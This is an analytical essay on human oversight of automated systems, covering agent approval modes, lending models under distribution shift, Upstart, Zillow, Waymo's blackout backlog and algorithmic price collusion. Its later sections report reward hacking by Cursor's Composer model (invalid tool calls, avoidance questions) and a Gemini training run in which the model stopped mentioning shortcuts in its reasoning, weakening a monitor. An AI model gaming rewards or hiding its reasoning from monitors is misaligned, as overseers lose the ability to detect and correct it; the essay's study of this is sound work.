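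Auto mode's effect on oversight depends on what people were doing before. It replaces human review with a machine's for programmers who read every request, but adds a check for those who had switched the checks off. It also suspends the broadest standing permissions while it runs. At a firm on one of the affected plans, employees' approvals could have fallen sharply in mid-August because the supplier had changed a setting, not because the agent had improved or anyone trusted it more.

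People still review the work in the firms that Anthropic presents as examples. At Adobe, a team that maintains pricing pages for more than 90 countries runs agents in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, a self-driving company, agents work overnight and people review the finished changes in the morning. These engineers now approve results instead of individual steps. They may also have more results to approve, since adopters of auto mode submit about 25 percent more changes. Auto mode may not explain that whole difference, because firms that already worked faster may have been quicker to adopt it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

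Anthropic has also argued for this direction in public policy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the company's view that requiring approval of every action creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that governments should avoid mandating particular patterns of interaction. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this position, because agents that wait for permission do less work. Still, the 97 percent figure supports its point that if a rule required approvals, people would approve a great many actions, but it would be unclear how much they had reviewed them.

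### When there is too much to read

People at Anthropic now spend more of their time managing agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent.

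Meta-work is broader than review and includes building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that employees in the study also wrote specifications for runs with many agents, gave agents performance reviews and set one agent to check another's output. The 22 percent is a share of employees' Claude sessions, not of their working hours or of the decisions that a person checks. It still counts against the idea that oversight simply shrinks as agents improve, because even if approvals may disappear, designing and monitoring what replaces them also takes work.

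Nobody could go back to reading everything the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department, and the table compares them with a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
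| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through about 9 percent of the output. Much of it is presumably routine and not worth reading, but someone or something has to decide which parts are. The agents are poor at this. One engineer complained to the researchers that the agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency. Employees have responded by building an agent that sorts other agents' requests, which puts another system between people and the exceptions they are supposed to see.

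On the other hand, agents spent about 80 percent of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. If review had become exceptional, they should rarely have to wait. Some of the waiting may be harmless, since an agent that finishes in the evening could sit idle until its user returns in the morning. But the employees also describe constant demands on their attention, which suggests that the agents still depend on people more than the ratio of six to one implies.

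Reading less of the code has not visibly damaged it. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code, and Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. This is encouraging, but engineers chose when to adopt agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. People also reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so code that fewer people read might survive longer for that reason alone.

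Outside checks are valuable because Anthropic is both a supplier of AI systems and a source of the data on how they are used. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how well they oversee their agents' actions. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Similar figures from a bank or a retailer would be at least as useful, since few firms have agents do as much of their work as an AI developer does.

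### Firms that changed their minds

One survey suggests that some companies are moving towards keeping human review. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked its readers and panel members whether their organisations let AI agents make certain changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone, or were working towards that within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share answering yes to either fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

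The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16 percent worked for organisations without such agents, so the 56 percent is based on about 118 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This sample was not random, because respondents chose to take part, and the July survey covered different people. Plumb points out that more of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, 53 percent compared with 44 percent in July. That difference cannot explain the fall, because final decision-makers were the more permissive group in both months. If opinions within each group had stayed the same, the larger share of decision-makers would have raised the overall figure to about 77 percent. Among decision-makers, the figure fell from 88 to 61 percent.

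The survey's two groups of respondents probably differed in ways that their job titles do not capture. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly. Also, only 32 of the 56 percent already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, while the other 24 percent were working towards it. The fall may have been mostly in plans, because a company can drop a plan in a month much more easily than it can rebuild a process of human approval.

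Some of these companies had reason to hesitate. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61 percent reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers. Plumb does not claim that these failures caused the change of mind, and the survey cannot establish this. But such failures should lead a firm to raise its estimate of p, the chance that an unreviewed decision is wrong, and so send more decisions back to people.

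## What happens when conditions change?

Some of the agents that passed their tests and then failed in front of customers had probably been given cases unlike those in the tests. Engineers call it distribution shift when the cases a system handles come to differ from those it was trained on. A loan officer who signs every loan can act on news that a factory is closing, but an officer who sees only flagged cases depends on the system to flag borrowers who have since become risky. A system trained on last year's borrowers may not flag them.

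### How errors rise without producing exceptions

Statisticians describe the records that a lending system learns from with a joint probability, which they split into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

Here x is the information in an application and y is the outcome of the loan. P(x) describes the mix of applicants, and P(y | x) gives the chance of each outcome for an applicant with that information. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

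Suppose the consumer lender still reviews 800 of its 10,000 monthly loans and clears the other 9,200, but its system has improved further and now gets only 0.5 percent of the cleared loans wrong, or 46 a month. The system errs on 0.4 percent of salaried applicants, who make up 95 percent of the total, and on 2.4 percent of the self-employed. Then a large employer closes, many of its former staff start businesses, and the self-employed become half of all applicants. The error rate rises to 1.4 percent, or about 129 loans a month, although the system is as accurate as before on each kind of applicant. None of the cleared loans crosses the 2.5 percent threshold for review, so reviewers see none of the extra mistakes. The lender can still find out that errors have increased, because the system's own estimates now add up to 129 expected errors.

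A change in the link between applications and outcomes is harder to notice. Suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but a steep rise in local rents, reported in the newspaper, leaves many borrowers unable to repay. The error rate among cleared loans rises from 0.5 to 5 percent, so the lender makes 460 wrong decisions a month on these loans instead of 46, and its monthly losses on them rise from $18,400 to $184,000. Reviewers again see none of these errors. This time the system's estimates still add up to 46 errors a month, and the 800 flagged cases look much as they always did.

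The system's confidence stays high because, until someone retrains it, its score depends only on its inputs, and these applications contain no sign of the change. The accounts of the bakery facing a new tax also lacked any sign of what had changed.

Unfamiliar inputs can even make a system more confident. Suppose a model has learned from businesses with sales of up to $1 million that each extra $250,000 halves the odds of default. For a firm with sales of $5 million, the model halves the odds another 16 times, which divides them by about 65,000, and so estimates that default is almost impossible.

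Driverless cars can fail in a similar way. In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in such cars, says they often don't detect that they are in trouble and so don't ask for help. In a new situation, he says, the technology is "prone to overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure". On 4 July 2026 a man ran into a San Francisco street and lit a firework on the ground in front of a Waymo car with two passengers. The car drove over the firework as it exploded, and kept going until it stalled at another intersection.

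### Looking for shift

A lender does not have to rely on the system's own confidence. Banks commonly compare the present mix of applicants with the mix in the training data, using a measure called the population stability index. If group i made up a share e of the training data and makes up a share a now, the index is the sum over all groups of

(a − e) · ln(a / e).

By convention, analysts treat an index above 0.25 as a large shift. When the self-employed go from 5 to 50 percent of applicants, the index is about 1.3, so an alarm would sound at once. When rents rise and the applications stay the same, the index is zero, so the alarm would miss the more expensive of the two problems.

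More elaborate tests have the same limit if they use only inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of detecting artificial shifts in the images given to a classifier. The best general method compared the distribution of the classifier's outputs before and after the shift, and detection improved as the tests used more images. But a test with enough data will also detect harmless differences, and somebody then has to decide which alarms deserve attention.

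*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that a system's stated confidence falls too little as cases become less familiar. Methods that gave accurate probabilities on familiar data became less accurate as the researchers distorted the data more. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best, though it also became less accurate.

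Newer models know far more, so fewer cases are unfamiliar to them, but it is less clear whether they are better at recognising the unfamiliar cases that remain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions with no proper answer, for example because essential information was missing. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models about 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer. Models on the market in late 2026 are much more capable than the ones tested, and an unanswerable question is only one kind of unfamiliar case. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a system that solves harder problems will also flag the ones it can't solve.

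Waymo offers some evidence that newer systems carry over better to new places. Franklin Trujillo, who leads its expansion, told the newspaper that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. The fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, and by Waymo's figures the cars had 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Yet the company issued three federal recalls for software problems between December 2025 and August 2026, as many as in the previous 22 months. A Waymo spokesperson said the rate of unusual incidents was falling, but the total could still have risen because the fleet has grown more than fivefold.

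### Learning too late or too soon

Retraining can repair a system after conditions change, but only once outcomes under the new conditions are known. If the link between applications and defaults changes in January and the consumer lender learns of its mistakes a year later, it will have made 5,520 wrong decisions among its cleared loans by then instead of 552, at an extra cost of about $2 million. Retraining the system every night during that year would not help, because all the available outcomes would come from loans made under the old conditions.

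The lender can respond sooner by using early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, but these signs are noisy. Suppose a bigger lender sorts 50,000 new borrowers a month into 100 groups of 500, and 2 percent of borrowers normally miss the first payment. An average group then has 10 missed payments. By chance alone, two or three of the groups will have 17 or more in any given month. A system that reacted fully to one month's figures would tighten lending to those groups even though nothing about them had changed. Averaging four months of figures would halve the random variation, but the system would take longer to respond to a real change.

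Upstart ran into this trade-off in the third quarter of 2025. Its models respond to recent repayment patterns across the economy and in particular groups of borrowers. In July and August they detected signs of rising risk, so they approved fewer applicants, raised interest rates and offered smaller loans. Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which cut the interest that lenders could expect and pushed rates up further. The conversion rate, meaning the share of applications that became loans, fell from 23.9 percent in the previous quarter to 20.6 percent, while applications rose by more than 30 percent.

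At the earlier conversion rate, the same applications would have produced about 68,600 more loans, worth roughly $460 million at that quarter's average size. This estimate slightly overstates the models' effect, because Upstart's marketing had also brought in people less likely to qualify. It is still close to the gap between the $2.9 billion Upstart's platform lent and the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the company's shares opened 14.8 percent lower the next day, although its profit had beaten forecasts.

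David Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, told investors that the system was behaving "exactly as it was designed". Later in the same call, he said it was "maybe overreacting". Both can be true if the designers made it too sensitive, which is roughly what Gu, the chief technology officer, described. Upstart has a lot of repayment data, but its borrowers are a small sample of the economy, so the models were responding partly to sampling error. Gu said that engineers had since changed the calibration and expected the change to cut this unwanted variation by about half.

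The risk signals soon subsided, and Gu conceded that with hindsight one could call the episode "a bit of a false negative". John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation confusing because the overall market had shown no such trouble. Upstart's managers pointed to the strong performance of its loans, but this is weak evidence that the tightening was needed. Loans still made after a tightening should perform well whether or not it was necessary, and nobody can observe how the borrowers who were shut out would have repaid.

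The direction of the response seems defensible given the signals at the time, but its size was partly a mistake, which Upstart acknowledged by correcting it. Girouard's argument that overreacting is better than underreacting is reasonable for the banks and investors who fund the loans, because they lose some interest when Upstart doesn't make a loan but can lose most of the principal on a bad one. The damage was also modest. The conversion rate was still well above the 16.3 percent that Upstart (2025) reported for a year earlier, and PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026) shows that lending was growing fast again the following summer.

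Girouard also told investors that "we don't overrule the model" and that the company considers the model always right. Managers nevertheless recalibrated it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had believed this literally. The correction came too late for the borrowers whom the models turned away in August. In practice, managers gave up overriding individual decisions but kept the power to change how the system makes them.

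### Zillow and the pressure to buy

Zillow, an American property website, used a model to help it buy homes, which it renovated and resold. The model had to forecast each home's resale price several months ahead. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had just written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had recently bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for.

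Rich Barton, then the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and told shareholders that the forecasts had missed in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. These errors fit a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. House prices had risen unusually fast in the spring, so homes sold for more than the model predicted. When growth slowed in the summer, the same kinds of home sold for less than predicted.

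Press reports at the time gave a different explanation. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Business Insider* described an effort called Project Ketchup, in which managers who feared that Zillow was buying too few homes pushed to buy more, partly by making higher offers. Managers also reportedly limited pricing staff's freedom to question the model's figures. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had added to the model's prices. So Zillow, like Amazon with "Hands off the Wheel", may have reduced human review on managers' instructions, at a time when its model needed more.

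For any one home, the overpayment has two parts:

offer − resale value = (offer − model's price) + (model's price − resale value).

The first bracket is the managers' addition and the second is the model's error. Dividing the loss exactly would require the model's original price for every home, but Zillow's published accounts contain only totals.

The totals allow a rough estimate of how much the expansion added to the loss. Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,400 for each home bought in the third quarter. If Zillow had kept to its earlier pace and overpaid by the same amount per home, it would have lost about $120 million. On this estimate, roughly 60 percent of the loss came from buying more homes. Managers decided on this growth, including the part Zillow had already planned.

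Higher offers also change which homes a firm buys. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and a model overvalues half of them by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error is zero, so a test on all homes would show no bias. But if owners know what their homes are worth and sell only when the offer is at least that high, the firm buys the 50 overvalued homes and loses $1 million. If managers add $25,000 to every offer, all 100 owners sell and the firm loses $2.5 million. The model's errors account for $1 million of that loss, and the managers' increase accounts for the rest.

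Opendoor, Zillow's larger rival, bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter without needing a comparable write-down, which suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's loss. Opendoor took heavy losses of its own in 2022, when mortgage rates rose sharply and prices fell. Most likely, forecasting errors started Zillow's loss and managers' decisions more than doubled it. The sales that could show the model's mistakes also came too slowly to stop the loss. Zillow sold 3,032 homes in the third quarter and bought about three times as many.

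### When everything is an exception

Zillow's model kept producing prices when it should have flagged uncertain ones. Waymo had a different problem on 20 December 2025, when too many of its cars asked for human help at once. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

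Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars began to rise well above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area that Waymo had to report as needing outside help. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

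Several accounts report the 1,593 stops as a number of cars. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area that day, so the average car stopped about twice. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The effects on the city were still serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on emergency records, reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold; one call lasted 53 minutes. So people who had noticed a problem could not readily reach the company either. The agency found 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the largest number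 came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Halting a driverless taxi service leaves cars in the road, whereas a bank that halts its lending system stops making loans immediately.

An example with invented rates shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 3,000 cars depend on 70 assistants, about the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, and each assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a request.

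| Situation | Requests an hour | Possible answers an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each car asks every 30 minutes | 6,000 | 8,400 |
| Each car asks every 10 minutes | 18,000 | 8,400 |
| Each car asks every 30 minutes, but answers take 60 seconds | 6,000 | 4,200 |

In the first situation, the assistants are busy about 70 percent of the time. In the second, cars would send more than twice as many requests as the assistants can answer. The queue wouldn't grow forever, because a waiting car doesn't ask again, but the average wait would settle at about 11 minutes, with more than half of the fleet standing still. In the third, even the normal number of requests can be too many, because unusual conditions make each question harder to answer.

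Trouble in only part of the fleet could also overload the assistants. This could happen if 829 cars in a blackout each requested help about every 12 minutes while the rest kept requesting it every 30 minutes. Cars in cities with full power would then wait as well, unless the company handled their requests separately.

Review by exception saves a firm money because it needs only enough reviewers for the usual number of exceptions. This works if exceptions are largely independent, so that few driverless cars need help at the same time. A blackout can give hundreds of cars the same problem at once. A lender could face a similar surge if a change in conditions pushed 30 percent of its applications over the review threshold instead of 8 percent. Its applicants could wait at home, but a car waiting for help may block a fire engine.

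Koopman told Fortune that the blackout did not appear to have exposed a software failure in the cars themselves. He called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The distinction is useful, but the software and the staffing depended on each other, since cars that wait for permission need enough people to give it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which meant that a car could stay stuck even after staff answered its request.

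Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but they would not say how many staff it had added. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had called for more than this in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She argued that the federal government should make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

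Waymo's main remedy for an overload of human review is therefore to have its cars request fewer confirmations. This may well be right, since the company explained that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had few cars, and many may have been unnecessary. But Waymo has not published how many of the 7,000 crossings went ahead without a confirmation, so we can't judge from that figure how safely the cars manage alone. The ability to mark a blackout seems the more promising part of the remedy, because one person who knows that the power is out can inform every car in the area instead of answering the same question at each intersection.

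However, it only works for conditions that somebody has prepared for. Before the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo sent an employee to San Francisco's emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where passengers could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Its cars still blocked intersections, some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours, and several cars ran out of battery where tow trucks could not reach them. One of the recalls that The Star mentions was for cars that drove into flooded roads. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

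The industry calls such events edge cases. Matthew Raifman, who researches driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that many of them are unusual only for the cars. In a big city, it is normal for tens of thousands of people to attend a marathon or a festival on a weekend.

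## Can a system learn the wrong thing on the job?

A driverless car that stalls at a street festival has met conditions its training did not cover. A learning system can also go wrong when conditions barely change, because it may learn something from the results of its own decisions that the firm did not want it to learn. Two pioneers of computing argued about this danger in the journal *Science* in 1960, when the best-known learning machine was a program that played checkers.

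### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He gave the example of a checkers program that chose its moves by adding up weighted factors, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

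A surprising move in checkers harms nobody, so Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time but didn't know there was a reason to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they can't feel where their limbs are.

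Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Two decades later, commenting on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

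Samuel was right that the trouble starts with a human instruction. The bottle factory overproduces because somebody told it to maximise output, and the remedy is to change that instruction. But an instruction can have many consequences its author doesn't see, just as a person can know all the rules of checkers and still miss the winning move. Samuel's own program beat him, even though its intentions were "derived" from his. Wiener was right that people may not understand what follows from their instructions until it is too late to act.

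A lender can repeat a mistake for years because the evidence that would expose it never exists. This can happen even at a pace any clerk could follow, although Wiener attributed much of the danger to speed.

### The loans that nobody made

A lender sees repayments only from applicants it approved. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

Suppose the consumer lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8 percent. Its early records include 20 loans to food truck owners, three of whom defaulted, so the system estimates their risk at 15 percent and starts to refuse them. If the true rate is 5 percent, the lender was unlucky, but it will never find out because it no longer makes these loans. At that rate, three or more of 20 borrowers would default about 7.5 percent of the time, so a lender with 40 small groups like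 this one would wrongly shut out about three of them.

Retraining corrects the opposite mistake. If the system estimated a 2 percent risk of default for applicants whose real risk was 15 percent, the lender would approve them, more would default than predicted, and retraining would raise the estimate. Learning therefore tends to remove errors that cause defaults but preserve errors that turn away good customers. The system's measured accuracy may look excellent throughout, because the lender can test it only on loans it made. Upstart's records of 98 million repayment events have the same gap, since they all come from people who got a loan.

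Interest rates can create another loop. A three-year loan of $20,000 costs the bakery about $645 a month at 10 percent interest and $795 at 25 percent. If the system overestimates the bakery's risk and the bank charges the higher rate, the extra $150 a month may cause the bakery to default. The default then enters the records as evidence that the estimate was right.

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a partial way around missing outcomes that relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. If a bank assigns applications to its officers at random, the most lenient officer's loans show whether some applicants whom stricter officers would have refused repay. This works only while several people make decisions and disagree, so a bank that hands all its ordinary loans to one model loses the comparison. It also loses the occasional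 loan that an officer would have approved against the model's advice, which would have supplied the kind of record the model lacks.

The bank can replace these records by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it lent to 100 food-truck owners and five defaulted, its record would be 8 defaults in 120 loans, or 6.7 percent, and the group would qualify again. If the pessimistic estimate had been correct, about 15 of the 100 would have defaulted, and the bank would have lost money confirming it. Training a system only to avoid bad loans does not reward it for running such a trial, so somebody at the bank has to decide that the information is worth the money.

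### Shortcuts that score well

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from plentiful data. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Jackson and colleagues mention a simple case in which a coding model lowers the complexity score of its code by splitting it into artificially small functions.

Live learning gives a model more ways to learn the wrong thing. The reward depends on how the product records users' behaviour, which records the software discards and how it turns the rest into scores. A model can exploit a fault in any of these steps. Cursor, which can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours, found two such faults.

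The first case concerned tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose that on some difficult kind of task, Composer's attempts with valid calls fail eight times in ten, scoring −1 for each failure and +1 for each success. Their average score is −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Invalid calls never enter the data, so training doesn't penalize them. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, invalid calls become more likely. Composer did learn to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

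The other fault led Composer to ask the clarifying questions that Cursor's staff noticed when they monitored it across many sessions. Part of the reward came from edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. Suppose a successful edit earns one point, a rejected edit loses two and a question scores nothing. Editing then scores better than asking, on average, only when the edit has more than a two-thirds chance of success. A tenth question in a row still scores nothing, so the scoring never pushes the model back towards editing. The rate of editing would have dropped precipitously without a fix, according to Jackson and colleagues, who changed the reward function to stabilise it.

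Avoiding risky edits can also make a firm's figures look better. Suppose a model handles 80 easy tasks, on which 95 percent of its edits last, and 20 risky ones, on which half do. Overall, 86 percent of its edits last. If it asks questions instead of attempting the risky tasks, the figure rises to 95 percent even though the model does less. Cursor's reported gain in lasting edits may still be real, because dissatisfied replies fell in the same comparison, and users pestered with needless questions would probably have complained more. But a customer firm that saw only the figure for lasting edits could not tell whether the model had improved or was avoiding risky tasks.

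Samuel could have cited both cases as evidence, since the engineers found and corrected the fault in their own scoring. They could do so because they were tracking the rate of editing, and Wiener's bottle manufacturer had no equivalent measure.

### The model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Engineers can also look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, while o3-mini worked on coding tasks. The monitor could catch far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. It could even be weaker than the model it monitored, because a model about to cheat on a test often writes that it plans to do so.

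*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

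A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and training reinforces whichever change raises the score. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

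To estimate roughly how this affects a monitor, suppose the 26 percent increase in suspicious features means that the model took 26 percent more shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that relied on these mentions and never missed one would have caught 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start and 64 percent at the end. The number of shortcuts it could not catch would have quadrupled, but a firm that measured progress by counting suspicious words would have recorded a 61 percent improvement.

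Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning in general, which trains a model with rewards, need not have the same effect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that most of the leading models it compared could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that reinforcement learning did not make them materially harder to monitor. More recently, however, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

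Live learning could apply the same pressure without anyone intending it. If a tool shows users its reasoning and learns from their dissatisfied replies, some users will object to shortcuts they see in that reasoning. The model would then score better if it took the shortcuts but left them out of its reasoning.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

A system can also achieve the firm's stated goal by means its managers would never have ordered. Competing sellers who agree to keep prices high risk heavy fines. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could arrive at high prices with no agreement or messages between them and no instruction except to maximise profit.

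They simulated a market with two sellers, each of which paid 1 to make a unit of its product. If each seller chose its best price for a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each program could choose among 15 prices that covered this range and a little beyond it. Its choice depended on the two prices charged in the previous round, which made 225 possible situations. For each combination of situation and price, it stored an estimate of long-run profit, 3,375 in all.

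In most rounds, a program charged the price with the highest estimate for the current situation, and in others it tried a price at random. Afterwards it corrected the estimate for the price it had just charged:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate was 0.15 in the main experiment, and the weight on future profit was 0.95. Random trials became rarer as the rounds went by. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 rounds.

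By then the programs were typically earning about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Each seller would earn about 0.22 a round at competitive prices and about 0.34 at monopoly prices, so each program was making about 0.32, over 40 percent more than under competition. With three sellers the programs earned 64 percent of the extra profit, and with four, 56 percent.

To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Human cartels discourage cheating in the same way. A seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can make about 0.41 for one round, a gain of 0.07. Each round of competitive prices that follows costs it 0.11,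 so even brief retaliation makes the cut unprofitable.

Real petrol stations show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Among stations with competitors nearby, adoption raised profit margins by about 9 percent. In areas with just two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. Stations without local competitors gained nothing, so better demand prediction is unlikely to explain the higher margins.

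Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software. The researchers took this delay as a sign that the programs had learned to avoid competing. But the delay could also have occurred because a supplier released a better version during that year, or because station managers came to trust the software and stopped overruling its prices. The German data are therefore stronger evidence of a price increase than of learning in use as its cause.

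The simulations have the opposite weakness, because they show the mechanism clearly but in a market that hardly resembles a real one. Demand never changes, the sellers are identical, and learning commonly takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues point out that a firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand, but *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that programs trained this way generally failed to keep prices high against rivals they had not trained with.

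The result also depends on how the program learns. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* that prices were much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, by calculating what those prices would have earned. A manager could choose between these designs for technical reasons without realising that the choice affects competition.

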